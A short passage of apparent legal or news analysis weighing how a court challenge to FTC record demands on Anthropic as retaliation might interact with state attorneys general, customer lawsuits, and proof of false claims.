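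A court could still block the FTC's demands as retaliation, and the agency might then never obtain the records it needs to prove deception. That ruling would not clear Anthropic, since state attorneys general could seek the same records under their own laws and customers could sue. If the FTC did get the records, finding a false claim in them wouldn't disprove retaliation, because the agency would probably have to rely on what it knew in October to show that it would have sent the demands anyway.
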